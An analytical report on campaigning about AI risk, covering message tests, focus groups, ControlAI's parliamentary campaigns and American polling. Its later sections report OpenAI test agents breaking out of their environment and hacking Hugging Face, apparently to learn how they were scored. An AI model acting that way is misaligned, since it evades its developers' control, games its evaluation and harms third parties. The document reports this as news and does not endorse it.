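*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological explanations. One is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by dismissing the reminder or clinging harder to what they already believe. If so, people would notice a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" but then dismiss it.

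Another explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. In an old story, a ruler agrees to put one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard and twice as many on each square after that. The last square alone would need more than nine quintillion grains. Someone who finds this surprising may also find it hard to believe that AI that helps build its own successors could become uncontrollable within a few years.

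The remaining explanation is the self-reference effect, in which people remember information better and engage with it more when they can relate it to their own lives. Warnings about jobs are easier to relate to than warnings about an AI takeover, because most adults have had a job and nobody has lived through a takeover.

The message test did not isolate any of these mechanisms, and the paper calls its use of the psychology "inferential". Testing whether people avoid thoughts of death, for example, would require two messages about the same risk, only one of which mentioned dying. The ranking still fits some of the explanations better than others. Death does not seem to put people off by itself, since weapons of mass destruction also kill people, and focus groups discussing children kept returning to two teenagers who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots. However, the theory mainly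 concerns people's fear of their own death. The ranking provides little evidence about the explanation based on exponential growth, because none of the six themes separated fast progress from slow.

The self-reference effect fits these results best, because jobs and children ranked highest, but it fits only loosely. Participants aged 65 and over responded most strongly to those two themes, although most people of that age have retired and their children have grown up. People without children still ranked messages about children second. Similarly, *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 Americans for the website Clearer Thinking, also from October 2025, in which 43% were more worried about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more worried about themselves. People evidently can care about a harm that will happen to someone else, and whether they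 can picture the harm may matter more than whether it will happen to them.

Psychologists use "psychological distance" to mean how remote something feels. A threat can feel distant because it lies in the future, is far away, affects unfamiliar people or may never happen. Research on climate change has linked this distance to lower concern and less willingness to act. Extinction would affect everybody everywhere, so it is distant only because it is hypothetical and, for people who do not expect superintelligence soon, because it lies in the future.

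An experiment led by Tabi Ward suggests that a good story can overcome both kinds of distance. Ward and colleagues gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about biased facial recognition, a deepfake, a harmful chatbot or a chemical weapon designed with AI. One version of each story was about a single victim, and the other used statistics to describe the problem's scale. Every story raised concern about AI, but the single-victim versions raised it significantly more. Readers also rated those versions as more vivid, and the researchers used a statistical analysis to attribute the difference in concern to vividness.

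The most compelling story was about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. The stories about single victims of the other three risks came from news reports, whereas this one was set in the future. So a harm can alarm people before it has happened, at least if it is as easy to imagine as poisoning. The warning that "everyone dies" may be less compelling partly because it describes no particular victim. However, Ward's team measured concern, not action, and recruited its participants from an online panel that may not represent the public.

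### Anger and signatures

In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran its own preregistered trial in Britain, randomly assigning 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and then measuring their willingness to act. By the end, more than a quarter had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Safe to Say, a service that tests messages about AI on simulated audiences, has a page titled *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here’s how*, which lists the trial's critical finding as the difference between an issue's salience and its power to mobilise people.

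On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index measures every harm relative to the strongest one. If so, 14 does not mean that 14% of readers acted, and the absolute gap between the harms is unknown, because environmental harm might itself have moved people only a little. The petition's overall signing rate doesn't reveal the gap either, because it doesn't show which harm produced the signatures or how many people would have signed after reading nothing.

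The British and American results agree about extinction but are otherwise hard to compare. Environmental harm came first in Britain, but the American test did not include it. Children came second in America, but the British trial did not separate children's use of AI companions from damage to relationships in general. Jobs allow the clearest comparison. They came first in America but scored well below the environment in Britain, so they may have led in America partly because environmental harm was not tested there. The American test asked people to choose the most compelling message, whereas Social Change Lab's British trial measured what people were willing to do after reading one. The British method gives better evidence about mobilisation, because people often don't know what influences them.

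The AI harms that concern people most are not always the ones they are most willing to act on. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that Social Change Lab found the greatest concern about AI-enabled warfare, and infers that warfare is the harm most likely to prompt protest. The index does not support this inference, because the environment ranked first. One possible reason is that people horrified by autonomous weapons may see nothing useful to do about them, whereas opponents of a planned data centre can protest at the site or lobby its owner and the planning committee.

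Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. People were also more willing to act on current harms and on harms to others, especially those they felt responsible for. Social Change Lab had expected anger to matter. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), it put grievances first among five ingredients of a successful movement and called anger the most obvious one.

This does not prove that making people angry makes them act. The trial randomised what people read, not how they felt, and people who were already inclined to act may also be quicker to anger. *Engaging through enraging*, a paper on climate change, likewise notes that angry people do more for the climate but that there is little evidence their anger is the cause. According to PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online*, Stefan Leach and colleagues analysed over a million social media posts linking to Change.org petitions.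 Posts expressing moral outrage were more likely to go viral but were not associated with more signatures.

The timing of a test can also affect its results. Anger about child safety surged in the British participants' written answers in the week when the scandal over sexual images made with the chatbot Grok peaked. Internet searches show a similar effect over a longer period. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement of 2023 and the international summits that followed, then rose in August 2025 along with searches about a 16-year-old's suicide. People made these searches without a researcher asking them to, though searching for a subject isn't the same as demanding a law.

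### What makes catastrophe believable

The tests so far compared present harms against extinction, but the research firm Engagious put both into one speech. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences gain or lose their support.

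The speech began with current problems such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then moved on to people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain control over others, and to AI that becomes a threat by itself. It ended by calling for six measures:

- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy;
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents;
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis;
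- stricter export controls on AI chips;
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing;
- more say for citizens over data centres.

In July, the speech cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, to support its warnings of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's system breaking out of its test environment and hacking the AI platform Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real.

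Engagious had expected that describing current problems first would make the catastrophes more believable. Yet conservatives in the July groups heard about the current problems and still did not believe in the catastrophes. This is the closest any of these tests came to examining whether concern transfers from current harms to catastrophic ones, and the result is slight evidence against it. In August, participants changed their minds after hearing about a small, real case of the feared event itself, an AI system outside its developers' control, rather than about harms to jobs or children.

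These were focus groups, so they can suggest how people reason but not how many Americans would react the same way. Engagious reports neither the number of participants nor their scores. It also made other changes between the rounds. The August speech openly acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and it called AI dehumanising instead of claiming that it makes people dumber. The Hugging Face story probably had most of the effect, since participants reacted to it so strongly, but nobody heard the new speech without it.

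*From Catastrophic to Concrete* makes a similar point about nuclear war. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, affected both public opinion and policy, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that people shut out threats to everyone. The paper explains that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that millions had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If this is right, the lack of a precedent weakened extinction messages more than the fear of death did. There is now a precedent for AI escaping control, but not for AI killing anyone after it escapes.

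People can also come to take extinction seriously through argument. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event lasted about an hour and included a short talk, a conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

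This audience had chosen to spend an evening on extinction, and its starting estimate was ten times the 5% median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The study had no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and an author. Even so, the result shows that arguments about extinction can persuade newcomers who listen for an hour. Readers spend only a few seconds on a single line in a list of 18 messages. Advertisements and petitions are closer to that list, so the message tests remain the better guide to mass campaigns, but the event is more informative about what might happen in a long interview or a meeting with a legislator.

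### From action to rules

Someone who acts because of a message about jobs may not want limits on frontier AI, the most capable systems. Seismic and its partners measured which messages people found most compelling, not which laws they wanted. The British petition was for AI regulation, which is closer to support for such limits but could mean anything from rules on data-centre water use to a ban on superintelligence.

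*From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes how the gap might close. Public anger over chatbots and suicide could lead to broad rules, such as compulsory testing and whistleblower protection. Regulators could learn to enforce these rules on chatbots, then apply them to catastrophic risks. The paper compares this with how worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into a single cause called "the environment". It also acknowledges that the process could stop at age limits and parental controls, or provoke opponents into calling it a moral panic. Its survey tested only the messages, so it provides no evidence about which outcome is more likely.

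The first Engagious round is more helpful here because participants heard six specific proposals. They supported all of them whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Several, such as the tests and the kill switch, would apply to dangerous frontier systems. This is the best evidence in these studies that people can back rules against catastrophe without transferring their concern from present harms to catastrophic risk. It is weaker evidence that present harms cause such support, since participants may have liked the kill switch before they heard the speech.

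People in a focus group can also support rules without giving anything up. Engagious does not report asking anyone to accept slower medical progress or higher prices in return for the rules. It did test a speech for the other side, full of promises about health, food and economic growth, and participants disbelieved many of them. But the memo says that the speech contained many weak arguments, and AI companies have the money to produce a better one. Some conservative men raised a strong objection unprompted, that rules on American companies would do nothing to restrain China. Most of them favoured a binding international agreement, a much more ambitious measure than anything on the list.

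Most of these testers want AI regulated or work with people who do. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues openly for mobilising the public, and Social Change Lab's proposal promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could "use immediately". These views probably don't explain why extinction ranked last, because people who fear extinction would presumably have liked to learn that talking about it works. Their optimism that concern about present harms will lead to rules on catastrophe deserves more suspicion, because they have good reason to hope for it and did not test it.

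In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026), a computer scientist who favours faster AI development, respects people who sincerely believe that AI may cause extinction, but criticises organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. He argues that people already think data centres do far more environmental damage than they do. Whether or not he is right, the tests measured how persuasive each harm was, not how large it was. A campaign that chooses its subject by persuasiveness alone may exaggerate a minor problem and lose people's trust when they find out.

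A movement built on present harms may also get the wrong laws. If the environment mobilises people best, the movement may care mostly about water and electricity, and a company could satisfy it with a cleaner data centre that trains an even more dangerous model. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, warns that safety advocates who build a popular movement cannot control it. That makes any coalition based on present harms even more fragile.

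### A direct test of transfer

People who worry about one AI harm tend to worry about others. The Clearer Thinking survey asked about 16 concerns, and every pair was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48 (1 would be a perfect match). Travis M. also found that a single factor accounted for about half the variation in answers, whereas Hoes and Gilardi found separate clusters for immediate and existential risks. But even a strong correlation would not show that worry about one harm leads to worry about another, because some people may distrust technology companies and so worry about everything they make.

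An experiment could settle the matter by randomly dividing people into four groups:

| Group | What its members read |
|---|---|
| Control | An article that has nothing to do with AI |
| Present harm | The story of a teenager harmed by a chatbot |
| Present harm with a link | The same story, plus the argument that developers who cannot control a chatbot may fail to control a far more capable system |
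| Catastrophe | The case that a superintelligence could cause extinction |

Afterwards, participants would rate their worry about an AI catastrophe before any question described one. They could then sign two real petitions, one for child-safety rules on chatbots and one for limits on training the most capable models. The second petition would state a drawback, such as a longer wait for new medicines. Researchers would repeat the questions a month later, because an effect that fades within days is of little use to a campaign.

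Any transfer of concern from near-term harms to catastrophic risk is likely to be small. Researchers would need about 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups at the usual 5% significance threshold. A study with four groups would need roughly 6,300 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three studies.

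If the present-harm group worried more about catastrophe than the control group, concern would have transferred without the linking argument. If only the group that read the linking argument worried more, campaigners would have to make the connection themselves. If the present-harm group signed the petition on training limits more often but worried no more about catastrophe, the political claim would hold without transfer. If it signed only the petition on chatbots, a campaign about children would probably win little beyond rules for children.

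## ControlAI's campaigns on deepfakes and on superintelligence

ControlAI is a British non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. It campaigned against deepfakes from December 2023 to June 2024, and since December 2024 it has openly warned legislators about extinction. The message tests measured how the public responds to such subjects, while ControlAI raised these subjects with legislators, although it never presented the two side by side.

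### A ban along the whole supply chain

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* on deepfakes defined them as AI-generated voices, images or videos of real people, made without consent in order to produce sexual imagery, commit fraud or undermine democracy. It argued that existing law only slowed the sharing of sexual fakes. ControlAI wanted everyone involved to be legally liable, from the companies that produce the technology to the people who make deepfakes or help spread them. It offered MPs a draft amendment to attach to other legislation and a complete draft bill. The statement did not mention extinction.

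According to ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes*, 64 legislators from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland endorsed the ban. A motion in the Scottish Parliament supported ControlAI by name. ControlAI also led a coalition of organisations, most of which did not work on AI risk. Britain has since tightened its law on sexual deepfakes, but many other groups had pressed for that, and ControlAI does not list a change in the law among the campaign's achievements.

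The need for funding helps explain why ControlAI, an organisation worried about extinction, started with deepfakes. Gabriel Alfour, who devised its later strategy, writes in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026) that ControlAI ran several short campaigns "to get things going funding-wise". It then raised enough money for a long campaign about superintelligence.

### Briefings about extinction

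In the superintelligence campaign, ControlAI's staff email legislators and meet those who reply. At these meetings, staff tell the legislators that superintelligence could cause human extinction and ask them to sign a statement. The newer *Campaign Statement* notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called for reducing the risk of extinction. It praises specialised AI for science and medicine but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI.

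The statement is milder than what ControlAI wants. *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025) reports that ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, wants countries to prohibit superintelligence altogether. The statement calls for binding regulation, which could mean no more than compulsory testing, so signing it is not a promise to vote for a ban. Signatories also don't have to share the fear of extinction, because the statement says only that experts have warned of it.

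The most detailed assessment of the campaign is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, so they are only partly independent. They count 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, including 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. About 48.5% of the legislators who met ControlAI and were not already supporters later signed. That rate is high, but legislators who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email.

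The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In the 8 January debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one peer urged the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres in an AI emergency.

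Sobel went further on 8 September by introducing a bill that ControlAI had drafted. It would ban AI that can seriously damage national security by getting around human authorities, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Offenders could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government declined, and bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without its help. However, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks.

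On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of it. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) does not connect the warning with ControlAI. The campaign may have contributed, but OpenAI's system had already broken into Hugging Face by then, which could have alarmed the prime minister even without a briefing.

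### Counting supporters

| | Deepfakes | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2023 to June 2024 | December 2024 to May 2026 |
| Length | 7 months | 16 months |
| Supporters | 64 | 125 |
| Supporters per month | 9.1 | 7.8 |
| MPs among them | 41 | about 46 |
| MPs per month | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Staff working on UK legislators | no figure given | about 3 |

The deepfake campaign recruited supporters slightly faster overall than the superintelligence campaign, and about twice as fast among MPs, who have far more power over legislation than peers do. Its rate is uncertain because in January 2025 ControlAI's deepfake page still described the campaign as running and already gave the total as 64 supporters. If the last supporters joined only then, the rate falls to between four and five a month. But about 14 of the listed MPs left Parliament at the July 2024 general election and almost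 certainly joined before it.

With three advisers working for sixteen months, or four years of one person's work, the superintelligence campaign gained about 31 supporters per adviser per year. Its growth then seems to have slowed. At the end of July 2026, Ahmed (2026) still reported "more than 125" supporters in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

ControlAI's deepfake page lists 63 people by name, and 22 of them (35%) also appear on the superintelligence list. The 22 include Sobel and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary. Excluding the 14 or so people who lost their seats or stood down in 2024 raises the share to about 45%. According to lgonza's figures, about 8.9% of all British parliamentarians signed the superintelligence statement, so supporters of the deepfake campaign who were still in office were about five times as likely to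 sign as parliamentarians in general.

Legislators who sign one statement about technology are likely to sign another, whatever order the requests come in, so the overlap in signatories doesn't show that the deepfake campaign led the legislators who signed both to worry about superintelligence. Two of them, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, had worked on technology policy for years before ControlAI existed. Browne may have come to the subject through defence. In a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, Browne (2026) argues for a ban on superintelligence by comparing superintelligence with nuclear weapons.

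The overlap disproves the assessment's claim that the superintelligence campaign started with "0 parliamentary contacts and no insider help whatsoever". Six months earlier, dozens of legislators had let ControlAI put their names on its website. Of the six supporters featured most prominently on ControlAI's superintelligence page, three (Browne, Kidron and the MP Ben Lake) had backed the deepfake campaign. The claim may mean only that nobody had yet agreed to support ControlAI on superintelligence.

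Correcting the mistake does not change the overall picture much. Without the 22 earlier supporters, ControlAI still recruited about 103 people in sixteen months, or more than six a month. But the corrected figure does not account for how much a former defence secretary's name helps when a small organisation asks a stranger for a meeting.

The assessment also compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed. It omits the most obvious comparison, which is with ControlAI's own deepfake campaign. If only MPs are counted, ControlAI looks less exceptional, since the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 of them in about a year. But that campaign had well-connected leaders and a cause that most voters already supported, whereas few politicians had heard of superintelligence in 2024.

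### Why the comparison is not a test

Too much else changed between the campaigns to attribute the difference in speed to their subjects. The 2024 election brought in a Labour government and hundreds of new MPs. AI improved, and warnings about it became more familiar. ControlAI also went from asking legislators to support new legal liability in 2024 to asking them to hold the government to an existing promise in 2025. The campaigns were not independent either, because some legislators already knew ControlAI from the deepfake campaign.

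In a controlled test, ControlAI would randomly assign half of a group of legislators it had never approached to receive emails about deepfakes, and the other half to receive emails about superintelligence. A year later, it would ask both groups to support a ban on superintelligence. If more of the deepfake group agreed, starting with a present harm would have helped, and if fewer did, it would have used up a year and reduced support for the ban.

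Such a test would reveal little about voters. Alfour argues that persuasion is "literally the easiest step" once politicians have heard about extinction risk, and that the hard part is getting their attention and informing them. That is plausible for legislators, who can question an adviser face to face and whose job includes preparing for unlikely disasters, but much less plausible for voters, because extinction came last when researchers tested messages on the public. Voters also number in the tens of millions, too many to be briefed by three advisers, who can reach a few hundred legislators.

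So far, voters have played a small part in ControlAI's success. Its British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates produced only five to ten signatures. But a legislator risks almost nothing by signing a statement, while a ban on a potentially very profitable technology would set legislators against powerful companies. These companies also have better access to ministers than ControlAI does. According to the assessment, ministers held at least 530 meetings with the AI industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

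Public pressure may be necessary to overcome that advantage. In 2005 the environmental group Friends of the Earth began its Big Ask campaign, in which some 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three years later. However, public concern was already widespread by then, and mobilising people does not guarantee a law. Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters in 2023 and 2024, but the campaign produced only 10,315 emails to parliamentary candidates.

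### Four objections to leading with lesser harms

Some people who fear extinction prefer to campaign about jobs, bioterrorism or data centres because those subjects sound less strange. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page written with Yudkowsky to accompany their book, Soares objects that this approach is dishonest, probably unnecessary, aimed at the wrong solutions and too slow.

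The honesty objection is partly practical. A campaigner who privately considers deepfakes a minor problem will tend to make arguments that are not quite consistent, because the reasons for that view will be noticeable. Listeners will conclude that the campaigner is confused or hiding something, and will look elsewhere for allies and information.

Soares thinks advocates don't need to disguise their concern about superintelligence, because frank conversations about it have gone far better than attempts to redirect people to issues such as deepfakes. At one dinner, guests raised the danger of terrorists using AI. An elected official replied that his own fears were more urgent, because self-improving AI might exist within three years and might wipe out humanity. ControlAI's results are better evidence than this anecdote, and they partly support Soares, because many legislators will sign a statement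 that mentions extinction. But legislators signed up to the deepfake ban at least as readily, so the results don't show that talking about extinction works better.

The objection about solutions is that stopping deepfakes, or even bioterrorism, requires quite different measures from stopping superintelligence. Soares grants that the measures overlap a little and that campaigners can build support by pointing this out. ControlAI's deepfake ban had some of this overlap. By making developers liable, it might have led them to test their models more carefully, but it would not have stopped them from training a superintelligence.

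A final objection is that superintelligence may arrive too soon for campaigners to lead people gradually from familiar problems to extinction. ControlAI's history suggests that this need not take long, because it began talking to legislators about superintelligence a year after starting on deepfakes. But nearly two-thirds of its deepfake supporters did not follow, though some of them had left office. The objection also assumes that starting with extinction is quicker. That may be true for legislators, but it won't build a movement quickly if few people join.

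### Present harms as a way in

Transformer's April 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the opposite case. A protest that March against the race to build more powerful AI drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people in San Francisco, a city with a long history of protest. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres could attract many more. McCoy argues that the people whom a harm affects most "are going to fight the hardest".

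John Sherman, who runs an organisation that warns the public about extinction from AI, says campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". He imagines a family in Ohio. The father dislikes the new AI policies at his office, a developer is building a data centre behind the local school, and a teenager spends hours with ChatGPT. Each of them has a reason to want AI companies under control, even though they wouldn't attend a lecture on superintelligence.

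This is a good argument about numbers, but it is weaker on whether campaigns about present harms lead to limits on the most powerful AI, because the article gives no example of one that did. The article also argues that AI safety groups cannot match the industry's money without allies, which seems right whatever one thinks of such campaigns. Soares and Yudkowsky appear to accept some of this, since in February 2026 they met US senator Bernie Sanders, a lifelong critic of corporate power.

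Both sides agree that present harms matter in their own right. Soares says that job loss and bioterrorism are real issues. A woman whose colleague made a fake nude of her needs help whether or not superintelligence ever exists, and a campaign that wins her some protection does good even if nobody involved starts thinking about extinction. Soares objects to people who use her problem as a cover for another one.

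### Hiding a motive and stating two concerns

The honesty objection therefore applies to only some campaigns on present harms. A campaigner can state both concerns openly by saying, "Deepfakes are hurting people now, and I also worry that the same companies will build something they cannot control." The listener can accept either claim without the other. Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* similarly suggests pointing to real incidents such as deepfake fraud, and recommends speaking plainly about human extinction.

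ControlAI's deepfake campaign is harder to classify. Its statement left out extinction, but ControlAI was not hiding its concern, and Alfour says the group talked about extinction risks during this period. In the comments on Alfour's essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the campaign misleading and said it used cherry-picked statistics. He guessed that ControlAI did not really consider deepfakes a grave problem and mostly wanted to slow AI down. In reply, ControlAI's side denied that the campaign had misled anyone and pointed out that most people find nonconsensual pornography abhorrent.

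Nobody outside ControlAI can establish what its staff privately believed, but we can consider whether knowing their motive would have changed a supporter's decision. It probably wouldn't have changed support for a law that punishes people who make fake nudes, because the law does the same good whoever proposes it. It might have changed support for making companies that develop the technology liable. An MP who wanted to protect women but also wanted a thriving British AI industry would have had good reason to ask whether such a rule was meant to stop abuse or to slow the whole field. It is reasonable to leave extinction out of a leaflet for brevity, but it would be deceptive to leave it out when discussing that question with the MP.

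If a campaign group is open about its concern with catastrophic risk, opponents can ridicule its modest proposal on deepfakes by quoting what it has said about the end of the world, and some organisations may refuse to join. But a hidden motive would probably come out eventually, and that would damage the credibility of every other claim the group had made.

### Allies who mean different things

Honesty does not prevent allies from supporting the same words for incompatible reasons. Some writers on AI safety call this a conflationary alliance. Its members agree on a word such as "safety" or "control" because each of them means something different by it, and they discover the disagreement when someone has to write a law.

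In Britain, appeals to sovereignty may support different aims. Baroness Berger, a leading supporter of the superintelligence campaign, told Ahmed that success would mean major investment in "U.K. sovereign AI capabilities" and recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. Sobel told Parliament that a "truly sovereign" Britain could not allow superintelligence to exist. These aims are compatible as long as British companies build specialised tools. They would conflict if a British company wanted to train a system as powerful as the leading American ones, because a minister could cite sovereignty as a reason either to fund the system or to forbid it.

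A signature also doesn't show which AI issues an MP cares about. One commenter on Alfour's essay looked up five randomly chosen MPs who had signed the superintelligence statement. One of them, Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the commenter found either nothing about AI or remarks about deepfakes, fake nudes made with Grok, or the effect of data centres on the climate. Five MPs are too few to generalise from, but a shallow commitment would not be surprising from an MP who signed after a single meeting.

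The September letter is more encouraging for ControlAI because it asked for a ban. Its signatories included John McDonnell, Baroness Foster, Lord Goldsmith and Lord Butler, all of whom had signed the milder statement. McDonnell and Foster had also supported the deepfake campaign. So at least some of ControlAI's allies have kept supporting it as its demands have grown.

According to Transformer, Leicht worries that a movement which takes up every complaint about AI will drop extinction risk when it comes to passing a law. The article responds that extinction already ranks last among the public's concerns, so it may need a coalition to get into a bill at all. Both could be right, in which case the coalition would get extinction risk into the first draft of a bill but drop it before the bill was final.

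An alliance is safer when its members agree on a specific measure rather than a word. The proposed power to shut down data centres would work the same way whether an MP supported it out of fear of Russian hackers or of a rogue superintelligence. McCoy's broader view, that the underlying problem is a group of unaccountable billionaires, is a riskier basis for an alliance. A government could solve that problem by taking over the AI companies and then build a superintelligence itself. Many of McCoy's allies might consider that a victory, but Soares would expect everyone to die as a result.

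## American opinion on AI from 2023 to late 2026

If attention to present harms makes people worry about catastrophe, concern about extinction should have risen as Americans came to fear for jobs and oppose data centres. Polls can test this only where pollsters repeat a question word for word, because small changes in wording can change the answers substantially. For example, in June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters about banning a local data centre. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 57% chose the ban over a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% chose it over one with safeguards.

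### Concern about extinction

The pollster YouGov has repeated one question about extinction since April 2023. For *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI…* (2023), it asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. The table combines that poll with YouGov's November 2023 repeat, a 2024 survey described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and results from YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

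| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Concern fell by ten points in twenty months and then almost fully recovered. The later polls had about 1,100 respondents each, so two of them can differ by five points by chance. The two-point rise after June 2025 therefore means little, but the earlier fall and the overall recovery are too large to dismiss as chance. More people were unsure in 2026 than in 2023. Among those who gave an opinion, 53% were concerned in April 2023 and 54% three years later.

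The extinction statement of May 2023 came between the first two polls, and concern was slightly lower after it than before. The April poll may have measured a temporary peak, because it took place within two weeks of the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause.

Accounts of this period disagree on whether concern about losing control of AI halved in two years or stayed near 60%. The origin of both figures is unclear, and neither matches YouGov's series, in which concern fell by about a fifth and then recovered. They could both be accurate if they come from different questions, since a person can expect AI to escape human control without expecting it to kill everyone. The result also depends on which answers are counted. In spring 2026, counting only the "very concerned" would have given 18% instead of 45%. The choice of end date matters too, because concern had declined by the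 end of 2024 but looks stable if the period is extended to 2026.

YouGov's question also mixes how likely people think extinction is with how terrible it would be, but it did this in every poll, so the mixing probably didn't cause the trend.

### Jobs and data centres

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on employment nationwide. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found a smaller rise on its own question, from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, with a 13-point increase among adults under 30.

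Workers' concern about their own jobs hardly changed. In July 2023, 35% of them told YouGov they were concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, and in spring 2026 the figure was 36%. Most people who expect AI to take jobs don't seem to expect to lose their own.

Opposition to data centres grew much faster. They use a great deal of electricity, and neighbours complain about the noise. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll from early 2026 in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses.

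Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the best evidence on data centres because it surveyed mostly the same people twice. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area rose from 49% in February–March 2026 to 61% in June–July, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. The answers of the 1,241 people who responded both times shifted by about as much as the totals, so a different mix of respondents cannot explain the change.

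Yet these people did not become more pessimistic about AI in general. The share who expected it to affect the country badly over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, which could be chance. Judging by the people who answered twice, a rise of more than about two points is unlikely. This is the closest any of these polls comes to testing transfer, and the result counts against it. Annenberg did not ask about extinction, so concern about that could have risen separately. But anger about a local data centre seems unlikely to make someone fear extinction without also making them more pessimistic about AI.

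### The break-in and the September warnings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that neither company knew about it at first. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. This was far less serious than an attempt to seize power, but OpenAI had temporarily lost control of its own system.

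Direct warnings followed in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over the danger of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance of such a catastrophe within ten years at more than 10%. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all called for slower development, while President Donald Trump dismissed the warnings.

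Pollsters then asked Americans about catastrophe more often and found a great deal of concern:

- In a Politico poll of 13–15 September, which Anadolu Agency reported, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. That included 17% who thought it almost certain.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow its development but not stop it.
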